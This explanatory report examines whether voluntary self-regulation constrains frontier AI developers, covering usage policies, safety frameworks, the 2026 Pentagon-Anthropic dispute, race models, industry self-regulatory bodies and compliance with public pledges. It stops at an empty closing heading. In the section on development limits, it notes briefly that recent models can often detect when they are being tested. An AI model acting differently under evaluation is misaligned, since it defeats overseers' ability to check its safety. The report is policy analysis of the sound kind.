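# Whether corporate self-regulation can constrain AI developers under competitive and government pressure

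## What is corporate self-regulation in AI, and what would count as its working?

Corporate self-regulation in AI is when developers set limits on their own conduct that no law requires. A company may refuse certain uses of its models, promise to test a model before release, or give outsiders a vote on its board. The company can usually change these limits. Self-regulation matters most among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and described voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

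The usual argument for self-regulation is that legislatures are slow, partly because democratic oversight takes time, and that companies know the technology better. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, accepts this but warns that rules written by the largest firms tend to serve those firms, and that lawmakers may later copy them into law. That debate is about who should write the rules. Whether a company's limits survive when someone powerful wants them removed is a different question, and it became urgent in February 2026, when the US government cut off Anthropic for insisting on two exceptions to the military's use of its models.

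### The instruments

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a developer's models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits customers from using its Claude models to design weapons, track people without their consent or spread disinformation. Only Anthropic can change the policy. Anthropic's (2024) terms for some business customers make the policy part of the contract and let the company update it, so those customers agree in advance to rules that may change. Anthropic also enforces the policy. Its staff monitor use and can warn, suspend or cut off a customer. They can also loosen the rules. Under Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, for instance, the company may allow selected government agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis, after weighing factors such as how much independent oversight an agency is under.

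A safety framework links dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards a developer says it will apply. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach it, the company plans to maintain filters on requests and answers, access controls and security measures. Its chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them. The July 2026 version was the ninth since September 2023 and the fifth that year. Enforcement is mostly internal. The officer approves development and release decisions and receives staff reports of breaches. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

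Public pledges are a looser form of self-regulation. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which officials and executives had negotiated without public deliberation or a vote in Congress. A company can reinterpret or abandon such a pledge by itself, and Rost found no way to hold the companies to their commitments other than the companies' own reports. Rost rated the accountability of these arrangements as "failing", though this is one analyst's judgment. Consumer protection law may offer some outside enforcement. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points to cases that the Federal Trade Commission brought against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about AI. Treating a broken safety pledge as deception would go further than those cases did.

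A contract term is a limit that the developer cannot change alone, because the customer has signed it too. OpenAI published parts of its deal with the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The deal lets the military use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". After public criticism, the two sides added a ban on domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", though it covers only intentional use. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman doubts that this is much of a check. She argues that termination withdraws the technology but cannot undo a use that has already happened, and that a contractor's legal remedies may take months or years.

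The last instrument is the company's structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public mission. A board can weigh safety against revenue and still choose revenue. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees hold special shares that let them elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the company's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters once its shares are listed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

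### Limits on building and limits on use

These instruments cover two kinds of conduct. Safety frameworks mostly contain development limits, which concern how a company trains, tests and secures a model, and when it releases one. Usage policies and contracts contain use limits, which concern what customers do with the finished product.

Outsiders can more easily observe a company's restrictions on how its models are used than its restrictions on development. A customer who is refused knows about it and may complain, and sometimes the contract or a dispute over it becomes public. But outsiders rarely see that a company postponed a training run or skipped a test, and they depend on what the company publishes or on the access it grants to evaluators. Even good access has limits. Rost notes that tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that recent models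 can often detect when they are being tested.

In practice, limits on use overlap with product design. A developer can build a use limit into the product by training a model to refuse requests about weapons or by running software that blocks them. This matters in dealings with governments because a customer who wants a use limit removed may also want a different model. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) also connects use and design, arguing that a government can use its purchasing requirements to shape how suppliers design military AI before anyone deploys it.

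### Competition and government pressure

AI developers face competitive pressure from rivals, customers and investors. Rivals can take the business that a cautious firm turns down, or release a model while the cautious firm is still testing its own. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what others do. It argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Tillipman, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar point about military work when he told staff to expect at least one competitor, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

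Customers can push for fewer restrictions or for more. A boycott of OpenAI after its Pentagon deal helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. Investors mostly push for growth. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A company with bills of that size needs its revenue to keep rising, which makes it harder to defend any limit that turns customers away.

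Governments can pressure AI developers first through their purchasing power. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That is no longer much money for a frontier developer. It is little more than 1 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a developer should be able to withstand the threat of losing such a contract.

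Legal compulsion and punishment are harder for a company to withstand. During the dispute with Anthropic, officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private production for national defense. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026) relays policy analyst Daniel Castro's warning that such threats would turn a negotiation into coercion. But the government does not always use compulsion to loosen a company's limits. In June 2026 it took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's newest models.

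The government action that looks most like punishment is the supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which bars the product from specified government systems or contracts. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic in February 2026, and the company challenged it in court. The government presents the designation as a security measure, but whatever the motive, other suppliers can see what may happen to them if they refuse government demands.

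### How the US government buys AI, and which rules bind it

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, explains that agencies most often buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, on the same terms as other customers. The seller's usage policy is then the starting point, and the government has to negotiate if it wants broader rights. An agency also inherits existing terms, and can seldom change them, when it adds AI features to software it already licenses or orders from the Schedule, a catalogue of agreements that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated for the whole government.

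Agencies can also negotiate a contract from scratch, but this is slow. For research and prototypes they can use a more flexible agreement called an "other transaction", which falls outside the standard procurement rules. The Pentagon used this route for the four awards of 2025. There are no default terms, so a company's limits bind the government only if the company negotiates them into the agreement. The parties also have only the dispute process they wrote into the agreement, whereas under an ordinary contract a supplier typically has to keep working during a dispute and claim money later through a process that Congress set up.

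A contract clause is the narrowest rule that can govern military AI. It binds only the parties that signed it, so a limit that one developer negotiates does not apply to the next supplier.

An agency directive reaches further because it covers a whole department, but the department's leaders can rewrite it. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each strike. Another directive set off the conflict with Anthropic. In a memo of January 9, 2026 on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" term within 180 days. This term lets the government use a model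 for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy.

A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. Congress has not set the content of Directive 3000.09, but the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024, the annual defense policy law, requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The Congressional Research Service found in April 2026 that Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models. Congress could turn the directive into law or forbid spending on particular uses.

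Contract clauses and directives can change quickly by comparison. A White House budget office memo told agencies to add certain terms to their AI contracts, and GSA drafted a clause in response (*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, 2026). The March 2026 draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use every Schedule supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that it would override suppliers' safety policies. By June GSA had pulled back from that license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised clause was still only a proposal when *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) described it on July 20, and Congress had not voted on either version.

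### Three tests

In this report, self-regulation works only if it constrains the company. Whether the constraint is wise is a separate question. The Pentagon, for example, sees a supplier that can forbid lawful military uses as taking a decision that belongs to the government, and a more effective limit makes that problem worse in its view.

The best evidence that self-regulation works comes from cases where a company kept a limit even though doing so meant losing a contract, time or money. A ban on something no customer wanted to do is weak evidence. A company can also rewrite a limit before it has to give anything up and then comply perfectly with the new version, so its conduct should be compared with the text in force before the pressure began. Not every revision weakens a company's commitments, though. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its safety framework to let the Long-Term Benefit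 Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, according to the framework's public version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Another test is whether the limit changed what happened in the world. A company can pass the first test at great expense and still fail this one if another supplier does the work it refused. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the move against Anthropic. But a refusal can still have some effect if the replacement arrives a year late, works less well or comes with limits of its own. For development limits, the equivalent question is whether a rival soon released a comparable model without the safeguard.

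One test of self-regulation is whether anyone outside the firm can check it. Rost uses a standard from the political scientist Mark Bovens, under which accountability needs three things: outsiders can see the conduct, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost judges that US regulation of medical devices meets all three, because the regulator reviews products before sale, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. Voluntary AI commitments meet none of them, Rost finds, and outsiders learn only what the companies choose to disclose. For example, OpenAI says that running its own software on its own cloud lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines, the uses it says it will not permit. That may well be a stronger safeguard than the contract, but OpenAI is doing the verifying itself. The public also learned from OpenAI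 that the Pentagon had ruled out use by its intelligence agencies, and The Intercept (2026) found that the company's shifting explanations that week raised more questions than they answered.

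## Why would competition erode voluntary restraint, and when does it not?

A company that limits itself at a commercial loss bears that loss alone, while much of the benefit goes to the public and even to rivals. Economists and AI researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out when such a company will give up its limits and what would lead it to keep them.

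### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a limit that costs them business, such as a long testing period before release or a ban on a profitable use. Each must decide whether to keep its limit without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each would earn over the long run, in invented units.

| | B keeps its limit | B drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its limit** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 0, B earns 8 |
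| **A drops its limit** | A earns 8, B earns 0 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each adopted a voluntary limit. If B keeps its limit, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. If B drops its limit, A earns 3 by dropping its own and nothing by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping its limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop their limits and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had kept them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if no one is reckless and the executives of both firms sincerely prefer that both limits survive.

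Suppose a firm that drops its limit also faces a penalty, perhaps a fine, a boycott or the resignation of researchers it needs. A gains 2 units by dropping its limit if B keeps its own, and 3 if B doesn't, so a penalty above 3 makes keeping the limit the better choice whatever B does. A reputational reward above 3 for firms that keep their limits has the same effect. A penalty below 2 doesn't change either firm's decision.

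With an intermediate penalty of 2.5, A's best choice is to do whatever it expects B to do. If B keeps its limit, A earns 6 by keeping its own and 5.5 by dropping it. If B drops its limit, A earns 0 by keeping its own and 0.5 by dropping it. On these numbers, A should keep its limit if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Two firms in this situation could both keep their limits for years or both drop them within a week.

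A government can also penalize restraint. If a powerful customer imposes a loss of 2 on any firm that keeps its limit, keeping the limit is always the better choice only if the penalty for dropping it exceeds 5. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic imposed this kind of loss.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, give the general rule. Let p be the probability that the rival keeps its limit. Keeping one's own is the better choice when

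p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is the payoff when both firms hold, b when a firm holds alone, c when it drops its limit alone, and d when both drop. Cooperation therefore becomes more likely if firms trust each other more, gain more from joint restraint, lose less when a rival lets them down, gain less from cheating, or suffer more when everyone cheats.

### A race with a chance of disaster

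The table treats restraint as all or nothing, but real firms can cut their testing gradually. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that process. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

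Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won without the cut with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, they take full precautions.

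With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity leads two teams to take full precautions, which eliminates the risk, while for five teams the risk falls to 60 percent.

The paper reports the surprising result that risk increases when teams know more about capabilities. At full enmity, the risk for two teams rises from 50 to 67 percent, whether each learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. At half enmity, it rises from zero to 56 percent if each team learns only its own capability and to 42 percent if all capabilities are public. A team that learns it is weak has to take more risk to have any chance of winning, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public,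 the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity level, e, and reaches the maximum of 1 only if the lead is at least as large as e.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

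The effect of enmity in the model is awkward for companies that present themselves as the responsible alternative. A developer convinced that its rivals would build dangerous AI has high enmity (e), and so a strong reason to sacrifice its own safety to beat them.

The model depends on the race having an end and a large prize for finishing first. Askell and colleagues doubt both. AI development may have no end, in which case firms would only be trying to stay ahead. Latecomers in many industries also do well by copying the pioneer and learning from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, firms gain little by cutting corners to get there.

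### Newer models, and when restraint pays

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development. The paper models three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and building stronger AI, from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 4.1 percent.

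Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrative inputs, not forecasts. Gan uses the model to explain why the labs race. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The labs' impatience, and the fact that each bears only part of the danger it creates, would explain forgoing that month only if it lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The prize for arriving early must account for the rest. This conclusion is partly built in, because Gan sets the strength of the contest to produce the assumed speed.

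A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but no penalties or limit on speed, so in the model each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could lower risk by encouraging safety work. But even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the model's probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent.

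Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They start from a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for developers to slow down while safety research catches up. The heads of several rival firms soon supported the call, and the paper asks whether profit-seeking firms could do this without a government. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

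Whether competition erodes restraint depends on how large that risk is. In one of their numerical examples, if the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone, and lasting restraint is not. Above 1, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to go slowly together. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up with 0.3396, in units of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep the race going. The same trap appears in the two-firm table when the penalty is 2.5.

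Fear of disaster can restrain a firm as a penalty would, provided that the disaster would hurt the firm itself. A developer that loses control of a model may well suffer along with everyone else, but one whose model helps a government track its citizens or choose the wrong target may lose nothing, because the harm falls on other people. The self-interest that Fudenberg and Koh describe therefore supports limits on development more than limits on use.

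Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that information about rivals can support restraint. If firms can hide their internal models until release, one that abandons restraint can build a lead before others respond. In the middle range of hazards, restraint therefore survives only if the delay is short. The two results are compatible because the models differ in when firms can act. In the older model, each team chooses once, so it can use news about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. In the newer one, firms keep adjusting and can respond when a rival abandons restraint. The newer model is more realistic, since frontier developers constantly revise their plans. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay.

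Experiments offer some evidence on how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han in which two companies choose in every round between Safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and Unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. Unsafe pays better in each round whatever the rival does. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and at the end a company may lose everything it has earned, with a risk that depends on how often it chose Unsafe. In another experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose Unsafe more often. A laboratory game has no investors, regulators or employees, but the finding suggests that the losing firm is the most likely to abandon a limit, even if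 the leader is happy to keep its own.

### Whether another supplier steps in

When a developer limits how its AI can be used, a customer it refuses needs only one other developer willing to do the work. Suppose that five developers could do a job and that each independently refuses with probability 0.8. The probability that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the customer finds a willing developer about two times out of three, even though each one is likely to refuse. For a 90 percent chance that all five refuse, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.98.

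If one firm has no objections, the other firms' refusals will rarely stop the customer. When four developers refuse with probability 0.8 and the fifth with probability 0.05, the chance that all five refuse is about 2 percent. The customer can also ask again each year. Even if all five firms refuse with probability 0.8 each time, the chance that they all refuse for three years in a row is below 4 percent.

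But a single firm's refusal can still matter. By the same arithmetic, the other four firms all refuse with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. In those cases the firm's own decision determines whether the work gets done, so an executive who says that someone else will do it anyway would be wrong about four times in ten.

The assumption that the firms decide independently is doubtful, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same news and watch each other closely. If they tend to move together, a united refusal becomes more likely. For example, public opinion could be equally likely to be hostile to the work, in which case each firm refuses with probability 0.95, or indifferent, in which case each refuses with probability 0.65. Each firm's overall probability of refusing is still 0.8, but the chance that all five refuse rises from 33 to about 44 percent. If the firms always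 made the same decision, it would be 80 percent.

One firm's refusal can also make the others more likely to accept, because it leaves a larger contract for them and the customer may offer better terms to the next firm it asks. In the extreme case, exactly one of five firms accepts each time, and each is equally likely to be that firm. Every firm then still refuses 80 percent of the time, but the customer always finds a supplier.

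Government pressure lowers each firm's probability of refusing. If threats reduce it from 80 to 60 percent, and five firms decide independently, the chance that all five refuse drops from 33 to 8 percent. Punishing the first firm that refuses may make the others less likely to refuse, though they may become more likely to if that firm gains customers and recruits.

A customer that wants the most capable model may also find only two or three real alternatives, which makes it more likely that all of them will refuse. For limits on development, the closest equivalent to substitution is Gan's result that when one lab slows down, its rivals partly slow down too, so some of the benefit remains.

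### Customers, staff and the market for safety

Many competitive industries sell reasonably safe products. A carmaker that sells unsafe cars loses customers and faces lawsuits. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same reasons to be careful: customers pay more for reliable products, accidents damage reputations, and a firm that expects to be in business for decades will have to keep dealing with its customers and regulators. On this view, safety is part of product quality, and competition can improve it.

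The argument works best when the buyer suffers from the defect and can detect it before buying. A bank that buys an AI model can test whether it leaks account details. It can't easily judge whether the developer skipped a test for biological weapons, and it would suffer little of any resulting harm. Askell and colleagues accept that both problems are worse in AI than in most industries. They add that a company can't pay out more in damages than it has, so the threat of lawsuits does little to deter the largest disasters.

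They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, avoid a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces have together raised the minimum standard to a level most people accept. This is encouraging about competition but less so about voluntary restraint, because regulation and liability are imposed by law.

Employees may be a stronger check, because they care what their companies' products do and frontier developers depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire. Askell and colleagues treat the assumption that firms care only about profit as a worst case. They warn that it can be self-fulfilling, since a firm that expects its rivals to behave badly has less reason to behave well itself. Customers sometimes reward restraint too, as the 2026 boycott of OpenAI and surge in Claude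 downloads showed, but they reward limits that the public can see and understand.

Cooperation is also easier when firms compete repeatedly than when they meet only once, because they can punish rivals that cheat and reward those that cooperate. Companies can try to build trust, for instance by being open about what they are doing. In 2018, OpenAI made the unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Such a promise reduces the harm of losing, which drives the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only if rivals believe it.

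### Giving self-regulation an enforcer

Other industries have faced the same problem, with mixed results. The US chemicals industry set up a program called Responsible Care, and US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider INPO more successful. They suggest this may be because INPO has an agreement with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the program and impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care has no such agreement, and Askell and colleagues cite a 2000 study of it by King and Lenox for the view that self-regulation may need such sanctions to work.

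Two programs can't settle the question, particularly as the industries differ in other ways. A serious accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, so each operator has a direct interest in how the others behave. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that the industry created INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island. Thomas also describes the institute as unsupervised, which is hard to reconcile with Askell and colleagues' account. Both accounts make clear that the regulator watches the plants closely, so an operator that ignored INPO would still have to answer to the regulator. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few firms and a shared danger, but it has no equivalent regulator.

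Thomas, a Harvard law student, wants Congress to fill that gap by copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for firms that trade securities on behalf of customers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it, and a brokerage can't trade unless it is a member. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or bar them permanently. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals, which firms can then take to federal court. Minor rule changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days.

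In Thomas's version for AI, developers above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join the body. It would start from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes every major frontier developer except xAI. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further safety tests before release. The body could suspend the model and fine a developer that released it without those tests. In the two-firm table, this is a penalty large enough to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. A statute would also protect members from antitrust law, which otherwise makes it risky for competitors to agree on how cautiously to develop their products.

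The weak point is capture, where the industry ends up controlling the body meant to regulate it. FINRA's failures include missing Bernard Madoff's fraud, which led it to create an office for whistleblowers. An AI body might have a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical brokerage. Thomas replies that a dozen companies are also easier to watch than 3,000 brokerages, and proposes independent directors and an agency willing to step in. Thomas is less convincing on the companies' motives. The claim that Anthropic abandoned its earlier safety commitments because competition "left it no choice" takes the company's own explanation as fact.

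Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, would have private firms do the enforcing. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. A government would decide what result it wants, such as high confidence that a model does not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins, and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and one that let standards slip to win business could lose its license. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better testing methods, which they think governments are badly placed to invent.

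Most of the objections come from Hadfield and Clark themselves. A market of private regulators needs enough customers to support several of them, and Hadfield and Clark concede that it would struggle if only two or three companies built a particular type of AI. Regulators that depend on developers for their income may also help them cheat. Credit rating agencies operated without formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Federal Aviation Administration did not adequately oversee Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Both cases show the danger of relying on private checks without adequate government oversight. Thomas adds that proper oversight would require the government to run its own tests, duplicating much of the regulators' work.

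Whether companies must take part matters more than which of these designs is chosen. A pending California bill, SB-813, would license independent bodies to verify AI companies and give the companies that use them some protection from liability. Thomas argues that the bill would not stop a rival from undercutting the companies that joined, because the rival could stay out.

Both proposals deal with competition by making the rules bind everyone, and both depend on the government wanting those rules. Thomas limits the new body to catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, and gives the supervising agency the final say over its rules. In a regulatory market, the government sets the goals. Neither proposal would help a company that refuses a military use of its models, unless another part of the government sided with it against the Pentagon.

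## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have no equivalent of FINRA to enforce their commitments, so their record since 2023 shows what they do when nobody can make them comply. That record is hard to assess because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### The White House and Seoul pledges

The most thorough study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and protecting model weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model).

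The researchers split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague commitments, such as the promise to work on "protecting children".

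The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). Apple came last with 13.3 percent. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and they averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2 percent. That average is inflated because many companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9 percent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only 17 percent fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders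 who report flaws, averaging 34.4 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them. Protecting model weights is expensive, and customers can't see it. One would expect this pattern if companies mostly keep the promises that suit them, but the study can't establish that they do. A score of zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft.

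The scoring can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. And the scores can't show whether any company behaved differently because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report after six months explaining what they did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers every year on 100 indicators, has a similar limit because it measures openness.

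At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have. The promise to stop is a much better test of self-regulation, because stopping would be expensive. In May 2025 Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy helped it satisfy the Seoul commitments, but nine months later it rewrote the part of the policy about stopping.

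### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table compares the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, with the one it replaced.

| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
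|---|---|---|
| **General promise** | Anthropic will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. | Anthropic will carry out its own safety plans. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". |
| **If a model in training outruns the company's security** | Anthropic "will pause training" until the required security is in place. | For highly capable models, Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. |
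| **If a rival goes ahead without safeguards** | Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. | Anthropic makes no promise to delay. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. |
| **Future safeguards** | Anthropic must meet a required standard when a model reaches a capability threshold. | Anthropic sets public goals in a roadmap, which are "not hard commitments". |
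| **Reporting** | Anthropic publishes summaries of its tests and safeguards when it deploys a model. | Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in some cases with an outside review. |

The new policy contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation of greatest concern in the race models. In the two-firm table, this amounts to replacing a promise to keep Anthropic's limit whatever B does with a promise to keep it if B does. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom it would have without any policy.

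The old pledge also had an exception. A footnote in the May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. The February rewrite goes much further, because it drops the general promise before any rival has met that condition. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the pledge before the pledge had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

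Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had arrived before they finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards that more advanced models need. Anthropic's example was the highest security standard proposed by the research organization RAND, which RAND describes as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

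### Did competition cause the change?

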